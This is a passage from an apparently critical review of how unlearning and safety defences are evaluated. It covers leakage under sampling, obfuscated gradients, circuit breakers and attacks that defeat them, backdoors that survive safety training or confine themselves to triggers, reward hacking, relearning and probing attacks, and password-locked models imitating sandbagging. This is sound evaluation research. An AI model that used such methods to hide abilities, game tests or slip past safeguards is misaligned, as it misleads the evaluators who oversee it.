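WMDP has no control model that was never trained on the material, because repeating a model's pre-training without biology would be expensive. Its questions have four options, so researchers commonly compare a treated model's accuracy with the 25 per cent expected by chance. After NPO, Zephyr's accuracy was 26 per cent, regardless of how many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled.

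A model that didn't know the answers and guessed afresh each time would pick the right option at least once in eight attempts on 90 per cent of questions. Given the flat line, the NPO model must have been making practically the same choices every time, even though its accuracy matched that of a guesser.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence against RMU, whose score on four-option questions rose with the number of attempts. Some rise would occur even if the model knew nothing and varied its guesses. Open-ended questions, where another model judged whether the answers contained the hazardous information, give better evidence. On these, RMU leaked almost nothing when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but when both were 1, leakage clearly increased with the number of attempts.

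The NPO model's free-form answers leaked nothing, because many of them were gibberish. Some had strings of slashes and asterisks in place of the important words, and one turned into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. Reisizadeh and colleagues then added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option on the multiple-choice questions. The starting model chose it 12.4 per cent of the time, the RMU model 62.5 per cent and the NPO model 94.2 per cent.

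They interpret this as over-forgetting, although in an appendix they also cite the garbled answers as proof that NPO "effectively removes target knowledge". The first interpretation is better supported, because when a model cannot write a coherent sentence about a subject, its answers give little evidence of whether the knowledge is still there. Choosing "I don't know" is also ambiguous, since a model that lacks the knowledge and one trained to avoid the subject could both do it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that information can remain recoverable from a model's internal activity even when its outputs suggest successful forgetting.

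### Why two studies disagree about the entropy loss

Scholten and colleagues found that their entropy loss nearly eliminated variation in leakage. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the same loss, the model leaked slightly more than with NPO alone, at 0.246 against 0.206 with one answer and 0.764 against 0.745 with 128 answers. They conclude that substantial leakage persists under the method, but their test differed from the original in almost every setting.

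| | Scholten and colleagues | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-1.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Measure of leakage | Shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | Whether the answer implies the true one |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| β in NPO | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Term that raises entropy elsewhere | Yes, in some tests | No |
| Greedy decoding when confidence is high | Yes | Not mentioned |

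One possible reason for the disagreement is how leakage is measured. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so it can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model said that a writer of historical fiction "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", and this wrong answer scored 0.8. A narrow spread of ROUGE scores shows that the answers share about the same amount of wording with the true one, but some of them could still contain the secret.

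A more important reason may be that the re-run hardly lowered entropy. With the entropy loss, the model's greedy answers leaked on 25.2 per cent of questions. If the model had given its greedy answer every time, leakage would have stayed at about that level from k = 1 to k = 128. Instead, it rose to 76.4 per cent, almost as steeply as without the entropy loss, so the answers must still have varied a great deal.

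The training settings could explain this. The re-run used a tenth of the original study's learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Reisizadeh and colleagues list the higher rate for ordinary NPO on TOFU. If they used that rate in this comparison, the version with the entropy loss also had a weaker push to forget, which would fit its higher greedy leakage. The larger β would weaken the push further compared with the original study, because it makes NPO's pressure to forget fade sooner.

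The original result may be partly due to the sampling rule. Greedy decoding, used whenever the model is confident, removes variation by itself, and the top-p cut-off hides the least likely tokens. Both are settings in the software that runs the model, so anyone who has the model's parameters can turn them off. To the extent that the result depends on these settings, the method hides leaks without changing the model's underlying probabilities.

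Reisizadeh and colleagues also object in principle, arguing that unlearning should preserve diversity while ensuring that the model never samples sensitive tokens. This objection is fair if ordinary answers become less varied, but the term that raises entropy elsewhere is meant to prevent that and seemed to work in the original tests. A stronger objection is that, on the 25.2 per cent of questions where the forbidden answer was still the model's first choice, a more effective entropy loss would have made the model repeat it.

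## Defences that pass the tests they were trained on

RULE leaked least on TOFU, where its training had used the same questions and classifier as the test. Researchers who study image classifiers had worked out years earlier how training against one test can raise a model's score on it without making the model safer.

### Image classifiers and useless gradients

An image classifier gives each picture a label. Changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice can make it give the wrong one, and a picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. Adversarial training adds such pictures to the training data with their correct labels. Let x be an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. For each image, training should minimise

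max ℓ(x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε,

where ℓ is the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. Nobody can check every possible change, so developers use an attack to search for a bad one. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which altering the pixels raises the loss fastest.

The loss that an attack finds is at most the true maximum. Training can therefore lower the measured loss either by making the classifier more robust or by making the attack worse at finding the changes that still fool the classifier.

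Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, whose designers argued they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or otherwise useless for finding harmful changes to the input, even though such changes still existed. New attacks that did not need a working gradient defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

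One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to adjust the pixel. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding seemed to keep 80 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 per cent, so the encoding had improved the score while making the classifier easier to fool.

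In the original results, adversarial examples made for a different model lowered the defended model's accuracy to 67 per cent, while an attack with full access to the defended model lowered it only to 80 per cent. Extra information should not make an attacker less successful, so the full-access attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model being robust. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs, such as random guessing finding adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

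### Catastrophic overfitting

In those defences, the designers had broken the gradient themselves, often without meaning to. Training can also do it unaided. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a cheap attack that takes a single step,

δ = ε · sign(gradient),

so it moves each pixel up or down by the full amount allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on different attacks and then tested them all with a 50-step version of PGD, restarted ten times from random points.

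| Attack used in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random point, step size doubled | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Ordinary accuracy is nearly the same in the first two rows, so it doesn't show that one classifier has no protection at all. Accuracy against the training attack is misleading. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked a classifier through FGSM training. Around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumped while accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. A developer who measured only FGSM accuracy would have thought the training had just started to work.

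Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting and suspect that the training attacks were too alike. A single step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or ε, and the classifier learns to classify correctly only at those values. If ε is 8 of 255 brightness levels, it may classify an image correctly when a pixel is 8 levels brighter but not when it is 4 levels brighter. When they attacked the failed classifiers with PGD, the changes it found did tend to lie between the extremes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how training alters the gradient until it no longer leads to changes that cause misclassification.

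The remedy takes little compute. Starting the single step from a random point gives the classifier a wider range of changes to learn from, and a short PGD test on one batch of images after each pass reveals a collapse as soon as it happens. So a weak attack can be good enough for training, as long as the test uses a stronger one. Collapse is still a problem, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well other methods avoid it.

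This evidence applies to output diversity only by analogy, because a classifier gives one label per image and the lack of variety here was in the set of attacks.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training of language models has produced a similar pattern. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. One had ordinary refusal training. Another had adversarial training against GCG, an automated search for text strings that defeat a model's safeguards. The third had circuit breakers, the paper's own method. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer.

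| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training on GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer already in place | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

The adversarially trained model did best against the attack used in its training and had little protection against PAIR. It failed less completely than the image classifiers, since it also held up well against requests in other languages (4.7 per cent). Its earlier training differed from that of the other two models, so comparing its results across attacks is more informative than comparing its exact scores with theirs.

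Circuit breakers act on a model's internal activity. Training uses one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary conversations. For models that already refuse well, the harmful set contains answers without the requests that led to them, because a request might set off a refusal and the model would then never enter the state that the method is meant to change. As in the formulas for RMU, M is the model's activity and M₀ that of the starting model. On harmful text, training minimises

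max(0, cos(M, M₀)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. On ordinary text it keeps M close to M₀, as RMU does. At first all the weight is on the harmful text, and by the end the two losses count equally.

The first loss reaches zero once the new activity is at right angles to the old. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions meet that condition equally well. The later layers then receive activity that they never learned to turn into sensible text, so an answer can turn into nonsense partway through. Zou and colleagues accept this, and describe the aim as sending harmful processes towards "incoherent or refusal representations". They mention the refusal direction and the end-of-text marker as possible targets, but left both for later work.

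On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, and scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1 per cent. Zou and colleagues present this as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Low attack success rates cannot establish that, as one of their own comparisons shows. They also built a probe that monitored the refusal-trained model and substituted a refusal whenever it detected harm. Over five tests, the average rate for Llama 3 was 32.6 per cent with refusal training alone, 6.8 with the probe and 3.1 with circuit breakers. The probe changed none of the model's parameters, so it removed no ability, yet it achieved most of the same reduction. Its test was easier, though, because the attackers did not know about it.

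The protection also depended on what the training examples covered. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in its own category and in similar ones. Training on cybercrime carried over to other categories less well than training on broader categories did.

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, then made a few changes to one of the original attacks, which acts on the numbers a model receives in place of words. The original attack had succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7 per cent on Mistral, while the revised one succeeded every time. A chatbot's users can't supply such inputs, and Schwinn warns that the result may not carry over to realistic attacks. But the attack didn't change the models' parameters, so its success is some evidence that the models still had the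 ability. Tests on models with a known hidden ability give more direct evidence.

Neither study measured output diversity, and the broken text makes it hard to guess which way it would have moved.

Some newer defences deliberately deprive the attacker of guidance. Attacks that unfold over a long conversation often use a second model to score each reply and revise the next request accordingly. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each reply so that its meaning stays the same but the scoring model misjudges how harmful it is. This lowered the success rate of all seven attacks tested against GPT-4o. It closely resembles obfuscated gradients, because the harmful answers are still there and the defence only misdirects the search for them. Since the rewriting preserves meaning, a harmful reply would still be harmful if an attacker got one. The defence may well be worth having, but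 its results don't show what the underlying model can do.

### Misbehaviour confined to a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on whether safety training removes backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models harmful backdoors and then applied imitation training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

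This fits how catastrophic overfitting works. Suppose a model misbehaves on its exact trigger and also on phrases that resemble it. Adversarial training will probably find the lookalikes first, because there are more of them, and penalise the misbehaviour they produce. The model could avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether or by confining it to the exact trigger, and a test that never includes the trigger would give the same result in both cases.

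Harmless training data can have a similar effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. Anyone testing without the trigger would have concluded that the added data had removed the misalignment.

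More strangely, in most of their experiments, adding clean data created a triggered behaviour. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German answers, and training on 20 times as many of these lists produced them at most 4 per cent of the time.

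Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the training cannot determine which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the effect disappears in conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their formula, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

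L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 raises L to 0.76, while adding any amount of unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

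The constants were chosen to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72 per cent means little. The formula does predict the general shape of the results, including that general instruction data did not produce the effect in this experiment. It doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean data.

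The effect also undermined inoculation prompting, a safety technique that adds an instruction during training asking for the bad behaviour. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction and drop the behaviour when the instruction is removed. Clarke and colleagues used the technique on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is graded. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after this training.

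| Training data | With the inoculation prompt | With an ordinary assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reward hacking only | 6.7% | – |
| None (starting model) | 4.3% | – |

The 6.7 and 15.7 per cent figures come from the point in each run when misalignment under the inoculation prompt peaked, so they overstate the typical rate. The comparison is still worrying for anyone who screens training data in parts, because a developer who trained a trial model on the reward-hacking examples alone would have found almost nothing wrong with them. The models were small and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, so it's unclear how often this happens by accident.

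Both of these studies measure how often a behaviour appears with and without a trigger, so any link to output diversity is again an analogy.

### Image generators whose prompts move closer together

Studies of image generators come closer to measuring diversity. In a system such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which guides a second network as it turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. Many safety methods retrain only the encoder, so that a request for a nude picture gets an embedding like that of a harmless request.

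Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how far apart the embeddings of harmless prompts were before and after this training. For B prompts with embeddings zᵢ of length one and an average embedding z̄, the spread is

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖².

Multiplied by B/(B − 1), this equals the mean embedding distance used for sets of answers, so it is a measure of diversity. But it measures how much the model's internal representations vary across different prompts, not how much the pictures for one prompt vary.

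They compared the spread with three measures of quality. FID compares generated pictures as a group with real ones, and lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt overall. TIFA uses another model to answer specific questions about each picture, such as how many vases it shows or what colour a beak is. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model. Attack success is the average over five sets of prompts meant to produce sexual images, and the spread is relative to the starting model.

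| Model | Attack success | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 1.00 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 0.80 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.71 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 0.96 |

With DES, the model looked almost undamaged on the usual scores, as FID improved and CLIPScore fell by one point, but TIFA fell by 4.7 points overall and by 13 on prompts about food. The embeddings of food prompts had also contracted most, to 0.68 of their original spread. Yousaf and colleagues call this semantic collapse. FID and CLIPScore can reveal some damage, since both clearly worsened with AdvUnlearn.

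SAGE, the paper's own method, adds two terms to DES. One penalises any loss of spread, and the other keeps prompts close to their original neighbours. The first term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. This is better evidence that loss of spread does harm than the paper's correlations between spread and quality.

Contraction was a poor guide to safety. SAGE kept 96 per cent of the spread and was about as hard to attack as DES, which kept 80 per cent. In a stronger test designed with knowledge of the defence, one detector found unsafe images in 1.3 per cent of cases for SAGE, 6.8 per cent for AdvUnlearn and 84.5 per cent for the starting model. Damage to harmless pictures had not shown up in the usual scores, and there was no sign that it was linked to a remaining ability to make unsafe ones.

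Preserving variety carried some risk, however. In a smaller test, a simpler version of the second term raised attack success from 1.1 to 4.3 per cent, apparently because it also restored some of the old links between harmless and sexual prompts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacks on SAGE still succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time.

None of these three methods could have removed the ability entirely, whatever their scores, because they change only the text encoder and not the network that generates the image. Putting the original text encoder back would restore the starting model.

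### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* whether methods that change the drawing network remove a concept or only avoid it. They distinguish two mechanisms. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but pictures of it have become so unlikely that the model draws something similar instead.

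They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, using seven methods, five of which appear in the table. UCE and ESD-x edit the layers through which the prompt guides the picture. STEREO trains the model against prompts optimised to bring the concept back. The task vector method trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then shifts the parameters in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent is the same reversed training that researchers use on language models. Each figure is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, so lower is better in every row except the last.

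| Test | UCE | ESD-x | STEREO | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Optimised input | 71.2% | 65.9% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Picture begun by the unedited model | 62.1% | 54.8% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Extra noise while drawing | 21.9% | 30.7% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts, on request | 75.0% | 71.3% | 52.8% | 60.4% | 52.2% |

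All five methods seemed to work with an ordinary prompt. UCE and ESD-x failed the other tests badly, which suggests that they make the model avoid the concept without removing it. STEREO did well against optimised inputs, the kind of test it was trained on, but the concept came back in a fifth of pictures when the unedited model did the first 10 of the 50 drawing steps.

The noise test resembles sampling from a language model. Like greedy decoding, the standard way of generating a picture adds no randomness after the initial noise, and it almost never showed the erased concept. With a common random method, the concept appeared in 20 per cent of ESD-x pictures, and adding more noise raised this to 31 per cent. Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept, so the 31 per cent figure is a best-of-several score.

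Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the tests had no control model that had never been trained on the concept. An optimised input can carry information about the concept itself, and an image begun by the unedited model may already contain its outline. A model never trained on churches might therefore sometimes produce one and appear to have retained the concept. The low figures for gradient ascent are also ambiguous, since the method did much worse on unrelated concepts too, and part of its success may be general damage to the model. Even so, the noise test brought back a church in some cases where optimised inputs had failed, including with gradient ascent and STEREO.

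Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model drew in place of the erased concept, using 25 pictures per concept. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one consistent replacement, while the two ESD methods gave more varied pictures. If uniform outputs were a sign of suppression, one would expect the reverse. Their explanation is that avoidance sends the model back towards what it draws with no prompt, which could be almost anything. After destruction, they say, the prompt still steers the model towards the erased concept, and the model draws the nearest thing it still can.

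The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The researchers tracked the average embedding of the pictures as erasure grew stronger and compared examples by eye, but they didn't calculate a diversity score, and they acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes also produce a consistent replacement. It is also unclear which result looks more like ignorance. A model that had never learned the word "church" would presumably treat it like a random string of letters and draw many different things, much as the models that only avoid the concept do.

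## Testing what remains inside the model

A model can retain an ability it was trained to forget even when its outputs closely match those of a model that never learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a small model that had learned English and Korean and a control that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two hardly differed. They then trained both on Korean. The bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the control learned it slowly. Another model, trained from random parameters to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control.

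The two copies had nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model still held in its parameters. To find what remains in a model, evaluators can retrain it or examine its internal activity. They can also check whether these tests work by trying them on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability.

### How fast forgotten material returns

Researchers call retraining of this kind a relearning attack. The evaluator trains the treated model and the control on the same small amount of data, then measures how much of the forgotten material each model recovers. If the two improve at similar rates, that is evidence of removal. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving both models the same training budget. High accuracy after unlimited retraining is weak evidence that anything was left, because a model can learn the material from scratch.

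Recovery speed is hard to interpret without a control model that never learned the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to suppress a secret, then found that a single training step on the secret brought it back, and concluded that the edit had not removed it. But the unedited model, which certainly held the secret, needed two steps by the same criterion, and the paper gives no step count for a model that had never seen it. The result also depended on the retraining data. When the edited model was instead trained on background text that left out the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3 per cent for 50 steps.

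Training on the forgotten answers teaches them again, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained on some forgotten facts and tested others. Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had the year been 1949, and had a model learned and then unlearned that instead, its parameters should not be predictably different. In symbols,

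I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the original parameters, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the researchers estimated it by retraining. They applied three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers) to Llama 3 8B, then retrained it on 628 of the forgotten questions and tested it on 157 others. The questions were meant to be independent, so that learning some would not help with the rest. The recovery rate is the treated model's accuracy on the test questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

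Most of the knowledge from pre-training, such as the years of historical events, was still in the model. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, though this somewhat overstates recovery because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60 per cent, for example, a rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 53 per cent, which keeps about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

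The result differed for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate just under 35 per cent is about what this control would get, so the two methods may have removed most of them.

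Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts taught in extra training may overstate how well unlearning works on facts learned in pre-training. Their evidence comes from one set of invented facts, but the warning also applies to TOFU, whose fictional authors may be unusually easy to forget.

They also checked their test on a model that they knew still held the information. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birthdays targeted for unlearning, compared with 82 per cent on other birthdays. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83 per cent.

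The test can still miss knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that don't help a model guess one another, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

### Why harmless text can bring knowledge back

Retraining sometimes restores forgotten material even when the new data seems harmless. Earlier work concluded that this "benign relearning" depends mainly on whether the new text shares a subject with the forgotten text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in the comparison behind that conclusion. The sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so some models got more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak.

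When every set of text got the same number of steps and was judged by its best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. After a model unlearned the Harry Potter books, Latin filler text ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. But recovery was measured by shared wording, so part of it may have been a damaged model regaining ordinary sentence structure.

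Their test on TOFU is more convincing. They made a model forget ten authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names, which a model was unlikely to produce by chance. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered no names, even though its questions could contain the names being tested. Retraining on the second set recovered names after a few updates.

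Yoon and colleagues explain this by comparing how much unlearning had suppressed different words in the answer. It had suppressed the stock phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the name that followed. Training on sentences of the same form restored the phrasing, and the name came back with it. This resembles refusal training that changes only the first few tokens of an answer.

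The explanation also suggests a remedy: varying the wording of the forget set. When the researchers used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions before unlearning, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to keep the names from returning. The average score on authors the model should remember was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16. But the retraining data kept the original sentence form, so more varied data might be better at bringing the names back. An evaluator who retrains only on related subjects could easily mistake suppressed phrasing for lost knowledge.

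### Damaged models and other ways to recover knowledge

A model can resist retraining simply because unlearning has damaged it. To check for such damage, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured structural changes inside Llama 3.1 8B, both for the forgotten subject and more generally. Models that had changed mainly on the forgotten subject recovered substantially with little training. For instance, the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 percentage points.

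Different starting accuracies can also distort comparisons between methods, since a model that forgot less has less to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares model versions with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions before retraining.

Some recovery methods need no retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them on six unlearning methods: sampling answers instead of using greedy decoding, repeating the question's key words in the prompt, and quantizing the model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer digits. Unlearning often changes parameters so little that rounding cancels the change. After unlearning, Qwen3-32B stopped answering some direct questions correctly, and the table shows how many of those it got right when the recovery methods were used.

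| Unlearning method | Sampling | Rounding | Repeated key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.6% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| NPO | 39.0% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Task vector | 32.5% | 56.8% | 29.9% |
| RMU | 33.7% | 17.9% | 28.9% |
| PALU | 30.3% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so a high recovery rate is good evidence that the model still held them. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the facts were gone, since rounding recovered nothing after PALU but sampling recovered 30 per cent. The figures for gradient ascent rest on few questions because it had lowered accuracy on direct questions by only 17.6 per cent.

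Answers to multi-step questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. For example, a multi-step question might ask for the continent of the country where someone held citizenship, instead of the country itself. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since there are far fewer continents than countries. The study had no never-trained control to measure the effect of guessing.

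On Llama 3.1 8B, the three recovery methods restored at most 13 per cent of what PALU had suppressed, but PALU also halved the model's score on a reasoning test. RMU preserved 99 per cent of the original score but suppressed much less.

### Reading hidden activity

Evaluators can also train a probe to look for forgotten knowledge in a model's internal activity. They run the treated model on questions from the forget set, record its activity at one layer, train the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest. If the probe does no better than it would on a never-trained control, that suggests the information is gone from that layer.

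A probe can miss knowledge that is still in the model because the probe is too simple. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, have low accuracy on RMU models, although carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. The activity also reflects only the knowledge that a particular prompt activates, and the parameters may hold more.

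*Do LLMs Really Forget?* argues that hiding an answer and erasing it depend on different parts of the network. The earlier layers turn the text so far into internal activity R. The final layer, with parameters W and b, turns R into a score for each token, WR + b, and the software converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving R along some direction v raises all the scores equally, the earlier layers could store an answer along v without affecting the outputs, however far R moves.

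The argument gives a bound for each part. Let S be the secret, μ the average position of the activity along v for a given secret, and τ² the variance of unrelated noise along v. Let ε measure how far a step along v is from raising all the scores equally. If C is the text so far and Z the next token, then

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²) and

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ).

N(μ) is the entropy power, which equals the variance when μ is normally distributed. If that variance is 9, the noise variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, the activity holds at least 1.15 nats of information about the secret, and the next token reveals at most 0.0009 nats. Training the final layer can reduce ε to zero without changing the lower bound on information in the activity.

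The bounds show less than this contrast suggests, because only the second takes the question as given. If a question has only one right answer, the next token adds no information about that answer, so I(S; Z | C) is zero even for a model that states every secret. The first bound can be high for a model that never saw the answers, just because its activity shows which question it received. The geometric point still holds, but it shows only that a model could hide an answer this way.

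To test whether models retain content they no longer output, researchers took models trained to forget specific material and attached a new output layer to each hidden layer. They trained each new layer on 80 per cent of that material and had it answer questions from the other 20 per cent. On TOFU, news articles and hazardous biology, these probes recovered content that the models' own outputs did not show. For example, after unlearning with NPO, a model gave 2004 as the year of Elton John's stag party, while a probe three layers below the top gave the correct year, 2005. Models treated with RMU, another unlearning method, had looked safe under linear probes, but they leaked more than NPO models when the probes could write whole answers.

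A more powerful probe can also overstate how much knowledge remains in the model. The probe is as large as the model's own output layer, so it has the capacity to learn a lot from its training questions, which on TOFU almost certainly included other questions about the same authors. The model may also have known the year of a celebrity's party from other texts. The researchers compared the probes with the models' outputs, but a control model never trained on the facts would have shown how much a probe can recover from a model that never learned them.

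Even with a control, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Open-MMUnlearning* treats this result as evidence that information remains, not that the behaviour has been recovered. But if the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can attach a new output layer and read the information out.

The same researchers also used a method called PARS, which trains a model against continually updated probes. On news articles, it did better than a competing method designed to resist retraining. After 75 steps of retraining, its score for reproducing forgotten articles word for word was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for the other method. On TOFU, PARS leaked less than NPO before retraining, but both had a leakage score of 20.4 afterwards. In the paper's introduction, PARS is described as achieving perfect forgetting on TOFU, which doesn't fit these results.

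An internal measurement may still help predict what retraining would recover. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible forgotten knowledge was before any retraining. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. The score was also associated with recovery among models treated with the same method, so differences between methods don't fully explain the correlation.

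### Checking a test on models with a locked ability

To learn how often a test misses hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. They can make such a model by training it to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. An evaluator then applies the test without the password and measures how much of the lost accuracy the test recovers. These password-locked models imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

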